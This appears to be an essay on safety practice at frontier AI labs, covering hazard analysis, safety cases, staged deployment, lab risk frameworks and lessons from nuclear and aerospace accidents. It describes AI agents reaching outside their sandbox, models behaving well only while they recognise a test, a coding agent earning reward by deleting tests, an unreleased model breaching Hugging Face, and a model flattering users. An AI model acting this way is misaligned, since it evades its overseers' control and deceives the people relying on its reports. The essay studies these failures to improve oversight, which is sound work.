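A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. In the first example, the research director (controller) fails to carry out (type) a pause (action) while an alert about outside contact is unresolved (context), so the agent can still reach other people's computers (hazard). Writing out all five parts makes it hard to settle for a vague instruction such as "respond promptly to alerts". Analysts can instead require the run to pause automatically if the alert is unresolved after 15 minutes, and require someone outside the training team to approve the restart.

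In the fourth and final step, **loss scenarios**, the analysts ask why a competent person might take the unsafe action. The director may have muted the channel that carries the reviewer's messages. She may still believe that the agent has no route out, although an engineer widened the proxy's permissions on Thursday. The reviewer may have hesitated to telephone her because the last three alerts were false. Or the director may have seen the message and waited because the executives had promised customers the model by a certain date.

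These explanations lead to different requirements. The lab needs a telephone rota that it tests at weekends. Engineers who change the proxy must tell the people who rely on it, and reviewers must not suffer for a mistaken pause. Executives must let a delivery date slip when safety staff stop a run.

Rismani and colleagues found a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA doesn't usually cover, in which retraining, updates or wider use can change an AI system's abilities after people have designed the safeguards. In this example, the agent learns throughout the run, so a sandbox that held it on the first day may not hold it on the twentieth. The lab must therefore repeat its containment tests during the run and redo the analysis when the results change.

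This could have happened without any component breaking. The monitor detected the contact, the reviewer read the alert and the proxy followed its settings. Even if separate tests of the monitor and the reviewer's response time had both given good results, the agent would still have had the 54 hours.

### What goes into a safety case

Hazard analysis helps a lab identify what could go wrong. A safety case sets out why the lab believes it has dealt with those dangers well enough to go ahead. It starts with a specific claim, such as "during this three-week run, the agent will not affect any computer outside the lab". A claim like "the model is safe" is too broad, because no experiment could establish it for every use and every user.

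An argument then breaks the main claim into smaller ones. For this run, the lab might argue that the agent has no unapproved route out, that the monitor will detect any attempt to find one, and that someone will stop the run within 15 minutes of a serious alert. Each claim needs its own evidence. Security staff could try to break out of the sandbox, and researchers could plant attempted escapes for the monitor to catch. Managers could hold an unannounced drill on a Saturday night, which would have revealed the reviewer's lack of authority before the agent's actions did.

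The case must also state its assumptions, and reviewers should look for anything that would defeat the argument. Even if the monitor catches all 60 planted escapes, it could still miss up to about 5% of similar attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. The agent's own attempts may also differ from the planted ones. Robinson warns that the latest models may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A model that did this could make the evidence look strong when it was misleading.

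Someone must be responsible for each safety claim and revise it when circumstances change. Boeing told regulators that a new 737 MAX subsystem was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. But the system differed in important ways on the MAX, Boeing didn't explain the differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A lab would make a similar mistake if it reused last year's containment evidence for a model that was much better at finding security flaws.

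Kroll and colleagues recommend appointing critics to challenge the safety case, with enough independence and information to do it well. Experiments on team decisions suggest that a devil's advocate has little effect when her colleagues know she is only playing a part. The lab therefore needs critics who really doubt the claim, and a rule about what happens if they aren't satisfied. Without such a rule, staff can decide to launch first and write a long document afterwards. OpenAI introduced rules on safety cases in 2026, so this is now a practical question for at least one lab.

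### Hazard analysis in AI teams

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) investigated whether people who build AI systems use methods like these. The researchers approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, and interviewed eight of them for 30 minutes each. Four worked in industry, including the safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company. Three were consultants, and one taught software engineering for AI.

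All eight thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people saw hazard analysis as slow and had little incentive to do it. Some organisations had discouraged it, because a record of known hazards could make them look culpable if something went wrong.

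Interviewees repeatedly mentioned a lack of time. One had tried a method of their own at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work was never finished, because by the time a team had reviewed the existing system it had to start again on a new one. A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting its staff in STPA. Teams had to update their hazard spreadsheets by hand, and one company knew about specialist software but wouldn't pay for it.

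One consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate their newer staff. This is one person's opinion of other companies, so we can't tell how common the practice is. It is plausible, though, because a company competing for safety-minded recruits benefits from looking careful even if its managers ignore the analysis. A candidate could test this by asking an interviewer for an example of a launch that changed because of a hazard analysis.

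The interviews also show how companies can choose the wrong people or rewards. One team left a designer out of its discussions about hazards because he didn't have "AI" in his title, although designers often know most about how users misunderstand a product. Another company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This encourages warnings, but an employee whose warning led the company to fix the problem would apparently get nothing.

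The eight interviewees can't represent the industry, especially since the researchers found them through personal contacts and most of the people approached didn't take part. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and concerned AI products in general. Frontier labs now have far more money than most of these companies, so the price of software is a poor excuse for them. The labs' launch schedules probably make the lack of time worse.

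Rismani and colleagues instead tested whether STPA works on AI systems at all. Rismani did the analyses herself, and her co-authors reviewed them. She analyzed a Dutch system designed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, relying mainly on a published paper and a meeting with its developers. For an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For image generators that artists use to plan videos, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

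The analyses produced nine control diagrams. Identifying unsafe control actions required few changes to the standard method, but listing losses required more changes because people disagree about which harms from AI matter. The sepsis system shows why it helps to study people and software together. A test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy, but a doctor who misread its alerts could still make a fatal mistake. If the hospital required her to follow the alerts, the software would effectively control her decision, and the diagram would have to show this.

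A safety reviewer could face the same problem if her lab told her to trust an AI monitor's verdict. Lack of time also features in the image-generator analysis, which identified a scenario in which a staff member can't examine a dataset and set safety requirements before launch, so developers build a poor filter. STPA can expose such a problem, but Rismani and colleagues accept that a company must already value safety enough to spend money and staff time on the analysis.

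None of the three cases involved a general-purpose agent like the one in the weekend example, and the researchers didn't compare STPA with another method or check whether it prevented any harm. Different analysts may also draw different boundaries and overlook different hazards, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists. The evidence shows that a careful analyst can find plausible problems this way, but not how many she would miss in a frontier lab's training run.

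### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

A reactor engineer has advantages that an AI researcher lacks. She can calculate how much heat the fuel will still give off an hour after shutdown, and so how much cooling it needs. She can also consult records of how often pumps and valves have failed over thousands of years of combined reactor operation. Nobody can similarly calculate what a language model will do in a new situation. Developers choose the training data and methods but have little insight into what the model has learned. By the time they have much experience with one model, they are usually training another.

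Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may also look for ways around its containment. Developers are training agents in skills that include breaking out of sandboxes, and Robinson worries that the agents may become better at getting out than people are at keeping them in. From then on, he thinks, safety would depend on the model wanting to do the right thing. In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to solve it. By his account, then, nuclear-style discipline can't solve alignment, the hardest part of the problem.

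Mowshowitz makes this objection more forcefully. He agrees that OpenAI should hire experts in everyday safety, but thinks Robinson is asking for what labs needed six months ago. He thinks even an excellent plant-style safety culture would fail to control an AI system far more intelligent than the people running it.

But labs have many safety problems that require no new science. Somebody has to decide which tools an agent gets, keep a list of its network connections, answer alerts at weekends and revoke passwords after an incident. None of the requirements in the weekend example depended on knowing the agent's goals. STPA doesn't need reliable failure rates, because analysts use it to find unsafe situations rather than to calculate their probability. The lack of historical data is a much bigger problem for a lab that wants to claim the chance of an escape is below one in a million.

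Software companies have already changed their habits in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues cite site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Teams agree on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will accept. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up the budget, the team can delay new features until the service is stable. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

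The method works because managers accept the rule before they know which launch it will delay. But it also treats some failures as acceptable, which makes sense for a brief website outage and much less sense for an attack on another company. A lab could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as serious alerts that nobody has reviewed within an hour, and suspend new agent runs once it had used up the budget. The lab could then act before anyone outside it was harmed.

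Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that engineers don't need to reinvent safety for AI. They think researchers who treat AI as wholly new ignore decades of relevant knowledge. But they also reject framing AI as a possible disaster in itself, and they set aside speculation about future systems. Their examples therefore support better management of today's systems but do little to address the fear of an agent that can outwit its operators.

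Understanding the physics hasn't always prevented reactor accidents either. At Chernobyl, managers postponed a safety test for many hours so the plant could keep supplying factories trying to meet their production quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the conditions had become. An AI lab has no equivalent of reactor physics, but a production target could easily push risky work onto a tired night shift there too. The comparison is most useful for problems like this and least useful when the danger comes from the model's own aims.

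Better containment could also make a lab overconfident. If executives respond to a stronger sandbox by training an agent that is harder to contain, they give up some of the safety they gained. A safety case can limit this only if it applies to a particular model with known abilities and the lab has to make a new one when those abilities grow.

### Changing a lab's culture

A lab could adopt every procedure described so far and still behave much as it did before. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. Culture grows out of a shared history. It affects whether a junior employee feels able to overrule a senior one, but her decision will stand only if the organisation has already accepted the consequences.

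This is also a problem for Robinson's proposal, because he blames the culture on people whose success has made them very confident. Mint quotes him as writing that the moment needs a humility that doesn't come naturally to them. Hiring a few aviation experts won't change that if the same executives can ignore them. Documents can have the same weakness. An incident form or safety case helps when staff use it to make a decision, but it can become a time-consuming formality if they fill it in afterwards.

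Outsiders would learn more from how a lab treats people who stop work. The lab could publish how many training runs its staff paused over safety concerns, how long each pause lasted, who approved the restart, and how often an executive overruled the person who stopped the run. A year with no pauses might mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to pause a run. The lab could test this by staging a false emergency and seeing who acted.

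The choice of recruits matters too. Google DeepMind has hired nuclear physicists to assess misuse, meaning the risk that someone could use a model to help build a weapon. They need to understand weapons physics well enough to recognise a dangerous answer, but they don't need to know how power station staff hand over between shifts or investigate a stuck valve. Many physicists have never worked in a plant, so a lab could hire a team of them and still lack the experience that Robinson found missing at OpenAI.

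Someone who had run safety at an airport or a power station might not know how reinforcement learning works, so she would need an engineer from the training team to help her draw the first control diagram. But she would probably ask on her first day who could stop a training run on a Saturday night, and she would want to see that person do it.

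## The case for learning from deployment

Unlike nuclear engineers, who can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before anyone builds it, developers of language models have found many of their models' failures only by letting people use them. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system in stages, watches what goes wrong, and improves the safeguards before releasing something more capable. Anthropic (2026) also describes good risk governance as "iterative", and has revised its safety policy several times since 2023.

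### Failures that nobody had listed

When OpenAI first gave outside developers access to GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, its staff worried especially about political disinformation. Two years later Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at the company, and several colleagues reviewed how people had used it. They had found misuse that they hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products. A safety team in 2020 could hardly have tested for instructions hidden in a web page either, because models then didn't browse the web.

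OpenAI still gives this as a reason it can't match the rigour of older industries. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says each new level of capability brings complexity that makes aviation's standards hard to reach.

Staged release limits the damage while staff learn. A lab can offer a model to a few hundred testers, then to some customers, then to everyone. Most commercial models run on computers the lab controls, so it can withdraw a faulty one much faster than a carmaker can recall a car. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and found that the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update within days and said it would add tests for flattery to its pre-release checks.

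Jan Leike defends the same approach for alignment, arguing in Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." This works only if each model is fairly similar to the one before. Garriga-Alonso, the optimist who quit his safety job, expects that to continue because new models require a lot of capital, models improve rather slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth so far. The last reason describes the past, and the first two depend on today's costs and training methods, so a cheaper or faster method would weaken his case.

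Use by outsiders also gives a lab something to measure itself against. Anthropic pays people who find jailbreaks, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of those people combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and in October it declared the goal met by its own assessment.

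Some of this learning doesn't require a public release. Researchers train small models to have a known fault, such as deceptiveness, and test remedies on these "model organisms". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as "a testing ground for iteration". A lab that can reproduce a failure this way has less justification for letting customers be the first to encounter it.

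### From a test score to a launch

Even the labs don't propose to learn about every danger from deployment. Their safety frameworks cover the dangers for which that would be unacceptable, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the company tracks in advance. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly created by AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm comes too suddenly to stop or can't be put right afterwards.

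OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Staff run automated tests on a model during training, perhaps asking it to break into practice systems to see how well it can hack. If it does well, specialists examine it more closely.

They then compare the results with two thresholds. A model has "High" capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It has "Critical" capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, when someone could steal it or the model could do damage itself.

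Staff send the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. The group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In practice, Sam Altman or someone he appoints decides. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. If the launch goes ahead, OpenAI normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's test results, known problems and safeguards. Users then find problems that the tests missed, and staff can write new tests for the next model.

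The procedure can produce a result quickly. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This is a cautious standard, because OpenAI didn't wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

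But the framework's main checkpoint came at release, too late for some failures. A different unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The 2025 version still seems to be the latest published.

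OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an earlier set of checks. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. During research, when OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company admits these requirements slow its releases. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so outsiders can't tell which ones must go to the group.

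Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has similar thresholds called critical capability levels. DeepMind checks throughout a model's life for signs that it has reached one, and prepares safeguards in advance. Earlier versions required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. The April update added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section thin and notes that the company still relies on internal judgement.

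Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, relies more on the company publishing its reasoning. Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a Risk Report in which it argues that the risks from its models are low and explains where that argument might be wrong. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals such as the jailbreak project. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, has a say in major decisions.

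| | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he appoints | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff, with outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | Chief executive and chief science officer | The board and the Trust, on big advances in capability |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" | Internal governance bodies | Little outside accountability |

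The Anthropic row is based on Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the policy. At all three companies, an adviser who thinks a launch is unsafe has to persuade either someone responsible for the business or a board that may meet too rarely to examine every model.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptably low.

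Version 3.0 dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. It also separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it thought the whole industry needed.

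*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to give a company a strong reason to build protections in time, because it would have said that it couldn't safely train a model of a certain ability without them. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its policy and that governments would turn it into law.

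Some of this happened. Anthropic built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks of their own, and California and New York passed laws requiring such frameworks. But the policy didn't produce agreement on how dangerous any particular model was, especially in biology, and governments moved slowly. Anthropic could therefore have paused alone while less careful companies released equally dangerous models. It would then have lost customers and influence without making the public much safer.

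Every lab can use this reasoning, and if each continues because another has a comparable model, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to. The exception also requires Anthropic to judge whether a rival's model is comparable, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It was not the first lab to make such an exception. Since April 2025, OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

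In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting it wouldn't keep its promise. He still thinks the company broke commitments that others had relied on and made future agreements between labs and with governments harder. A companion post on thezvi describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Some recruits may have chosen Anthropic because of the old pledge, and they couldn't take back that decision.

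*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, is more favourable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI worries that other labs will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

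Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down without the pledge. In November 2026 it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which Dario Amodei called proactive, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But because such delays are voluntary, recruits and regulators can't rely on them.

### Separate or embedded safety staff

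A lab that learns from its own models also has to decide where its safety researchers should work. Suppose a training team rewards a coding agent whenever all the tests on its software pass. A safety researcher on that team would see the reward being designed and might notice that the agent could earn it by deleting the tests. A separate safety team might discover this flaw only months later, from the finished model's behaviour.

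The separate team has other advantages. Its manager doesn't have to meet the training team's deadline, so its members can more easily say that a model isn't ready. They can also spend two years on a problem that no current product has. An embedded researcher will probably spend much of that time fixing immediate bugs, and she may want to delay a launch led by the person who decides her promotion.

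OpenAI has tried both a dedicated team and a distributed approach. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in 2023, a Preparedness team did the research, testing and forecasting and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. By April 2025, after the team's head had changed jobs, the company had spread the work across several teams covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. A spokesperson said in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that OpenAI had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms.

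In principle this was a sensible compromise, because it kept the technical work close to the models and the judgement in one place. The risk was that some work would be no team's responsibility. A former employee told Obsolete that, while at OpenAI, they "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it or who was working on it. That complaint may describe the time before the change, so it is only weak evidence against the new structure. The committee's membership wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't judge how independent it was.

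OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness within its Safety Systems team in December 2025, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Seeks Head of Preparedness as AI Risks Move Center Stage* (2025). The company had evidently decided that one person should lead the work, about eight months after spreading it across teams. It hasn't published anything showing whether those teams had missed problems or whether more capable models needed more coordination.

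Anthropic has recently moved people in the other direction. It transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is a large change for a company where Glass.ai had found 119 people in safety-related jobs. The people it moved already know how the models are made, which is the main advantage of embedded staff. They will be less useful if they return to their old teams as soon as training speeds up again.

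Labs probably need both embedded and separate safety staff. Engineers who look for bad rewards and weak sandboxes should work beside the people who build them, but could report to a head of safety who decides their pay. Staff who do long-term research or recommend whether a model may proceed have more reason to stay separate. A small lab might not have enough experienced people for both arrangements, and would have to choose one and accept a higher risk of the mistakes that come with it.

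### Known flaws and growing failures

David Robinson, who wants labs to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, objects that iterative deployment lets failures happen by design. NDTV Profit reports that he expects periodic failures, whose consequences could become more serious as the systems improve. If the damage from a typical failure triples with each new model, the lab must cut the chance of failure by two-thirds each time just to keep the expected harm from rising.

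Brundage, whose team documented the early surprises with GPT-3, now regrets helping to spread the phrase "iterative deployment". He thinks the approach may have made sense briefly in the GPT-3 era but no longer does. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, he accepts that labs should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objects to companies shipping flaws they already know about, which speeds up the release but not the learning. He says the phrase ended up "giving license to sloppiness" at OpenAI and elsewhere.

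The flattering version of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and its other measurements looked good, so it released the model. Its staff had a warning but no proof of a flaw. A lab could handle such cases better by writing down, before each launch, what it expects to learn from users that it couldn't learn from further testing. If it expects to learn nothing more, it has no safety reason to release the model before fixing the problem.

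Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, told Brundage that he shouldn't regret anything. Roon argued that if people have now learned that it's too dangerous to make models much more capable, they learned it through iterative deployment. This argument has some merit. Arguments about rogue agents persuaded far fewer people before agents had attacked real companies, and a lab that had kept its models secret until they were much stronger might have had a worse first accident.

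But this defence is limited. The Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased model, so the lesson didn't depend on selling that model to the public. Somebody also has to act on such a lesson while rivals carry on, and that difficulty led Anthropic to give up its pledge. The company that was attacked had also never agreed to take part in OpenAI's learning.

### How bad the worst failure can be

Learning from failure works only if people can still use the lesson. People must therefore notice the worst thing any one model does, and be able to stop it and recover from it, before the next model arrives. It is not enough for the average failure to be harmless.

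The table shows why, using invented numbers. In this example, a lab releases ten models, and the first has a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster.

| What happens to the chance with each new model | Chance of at least one such disaster |
|---|---|
| It halves | 2% |
| It stays at 1% | 10% |
| It grows by half | 73% |

Supporters of iterative deployment are in effect betting on the first row. A lab can learn only from failures it survives, so the bet succeeds only if small failures and disasters have the same causes. This is often true in aviation, where a near miss and a crash may begin with the same misheard instruction. It would be false for an AI system that behaved well as long as people could correct it, because such a system would produce no small failures to learn from.

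Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its claim that hidden and severe misalignment is very unlikely partly on experience with the company's earlier models. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Amodei has given a reason to take that possibility seriously. He thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because they then have many more ways to act, including hiding what they do.

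He is nonetheless optimistic that good decisions can make the risks "very small", as he wrote in a November essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees about most of the problems with today's systems, but has the same doubts about far more capable systems as he has about Robinson's proposals. Past releases can't settle this disagreement, since none has crossed Amodei's threshold.

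If a lab uses each new model to build the next one, it may start repeating a mistake before anyone has found it. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. Until the wait ends, its researchers can use the model for safety and security work but not to make its successor more capable. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but probably not to find a fault that appears only after months of use.

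Some failures are already irreversible. A lab can withdraw a faulty model from its own computers overnight, but it can't update a stolen copy of the weights.

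## The case for outside enforcement

Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November 2026, but it could decide differently next year. Advocates of outside enforcement worry that labs could also abandon hazard analysis, staged release and any other measure they adopt voluntarily. A careful lab that falls behind loses customers and staff to a less careful one, so even sincere executives come under steady pressure to cut corners. On this view, safety habits last only if somebody outside the company can inspect its work and penalise it for breaking the rules.

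Inspection and penalties depend on each other. A lab that cared only about money would skip a safety check whenever:

gain from skipping it > chance that inspectors find out × penalty

Suppose a safety check would delay a launch and cost the lab $10 million. If inspectors discover one breach in ten, only a penalty above $100 million removes the incentive to skip the check. If they discover half, a penalty above $20 million is enough. Executives also care about their reputations and not hurting people, but a credible penalty helps the conscientious ones too, because they can cite it when colleagues want to hurry.

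### Whether careful people can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could ever be enough to prevent accidents. He developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water, so they reduced the supply when the reactor needed more.

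In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. He called it tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small faults there would eventually combine into an accident, no matter how careful the staff were.

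Perrow argued that tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands. Staff in a tightly coupled system must follow a fixed procedure at once, while staff in a complex one need the freedom to work out what is happening. He thought that no organisation could reliably do both, and that extra alarms and backups might make things worse by adding parts that could interact. Hundreds of AI agents working together on live networks would fit his description well, but a training run that engineers can pause for a week without harm fits it less well.

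Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley offered counterexamples from high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Crews there followed strict routines in ordinary conditions and deferred to those with the most expertise when the pace picked up. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the records of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. He had expected the high-reliability theory to fit the records better, but he found a long series of near misses, some of which safety devices had helped to cause.

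Neither theory directly supports better inspection. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power because he didn't think inspectors could make it safe enough. The high-reliability school is more hopeful, but even if its findings are right about aircraft carriers, they may not hold for frontier labs. Unlike navies and air traffic controllers, these labs lose customers to rivals that take more risks.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

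Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied how an organisation can lower its standards without noticing. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, which the designers didn't expect to damage the rings. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that a ring would still seal even with deeper damage, and approved further flights. Each time the damage recurred, they treated it as something they had already seen and understood.

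In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The engineers and managers held their reviews, wrote their reports and mostly followed the rules, but their idea of normal changed. By the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers who worried about the cold effectively had to prove that flying was unsafe, although under the rules others were supposed to prove that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

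The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, objected to treating past successful flights as evidence of safety. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, quote his conclusion that the erosion was a warning, and that earlier flights guaranteed nothing unless engineers completely understood the erosion. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the risk had really been 1 in 25, or 4,000 times higher, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. Those flights were therefore only weak evidence that the risk was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 25.

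### From the shuttle to AI labs

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They match four mechanisms from earlier research to three disasters and to the labs.

| Mechanism | Historical case | Sign they see in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: people who urge caution have to prove their case | Challenger's launch had already slipped several times | Competition makes safety tests look like delays |
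| False assurance: past success counts as proof of safety | Shuttles kept returning with damaged seals | Each uneventful release sets the standard for the next |
| Structural secrecy: specialisation and hierarchy stop information from reaching those who need it | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on launches |
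| Weak oversight: inspectors come to rely on the company | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX certification work for the aviation regulator | Labs write, test and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The comparison explains how such a drift happens better than it shows that one is under way. Barkett and colleagues chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens for organisations that avoid disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have few serious accidents for the amount of work they do, so the mechanisms must often be present without leading to catastrophe.

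Barkett and colleagues accept much of this, writing that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and frequent changes to safety policies could be signs of drift, but also of companies learning as they go. They suggest looking at what prompts the changes, since a lab that is learning would change its policy when new safety information appears, while one that is drifting would loosen it when competitors advance.

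Competition led Anthropic to drop a pledge and OpenAI to make an exception for rivals' risky releases. But OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face attack looks more like learning. The three known revisions are too few to show whether companies mainly respond to rivals or to new evidence, and a company can respond to both in the same document.

Anthropic's change also fits Vaughan's theory poorly, because NASA's managers didn't realise they had lowered their standard, whereas Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. An inspector who isn't used to a lab's habits can notice the kind of drift that happened at NASA, but competition calls for a rule that applies to every lab at once, because inspecting one company doesn't slow the others.

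The disasters also show that regulation can fail. Three Mile Island and Boeing both had federal regulators, and managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their own engineers on the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators who don't rely on the labs for money or access, and investigators who publish in full, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does. Inside the labs, they want written replies to safety objections, and people who can halt a launch without being overruled by the managers responsible for it.

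### What the nuclear industry built

Three Mile Island's operators might have been better prepared if their industry had shared its mistakes. In 1977 the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff there also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged, but the lesson didn't reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

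The Three Mile Island accident hurt every company that ran a reactor. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team spends a week or two watching people work, questioning them and comparing what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5.

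The scores matter because INPO has presented them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run company has had to face competitors whose business an accident at her plants could ruin. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the scores into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reinforces both pressures with its own inspectors at the plants and the power to order a reactor to close.

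The threat of closure seems to have been essential. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

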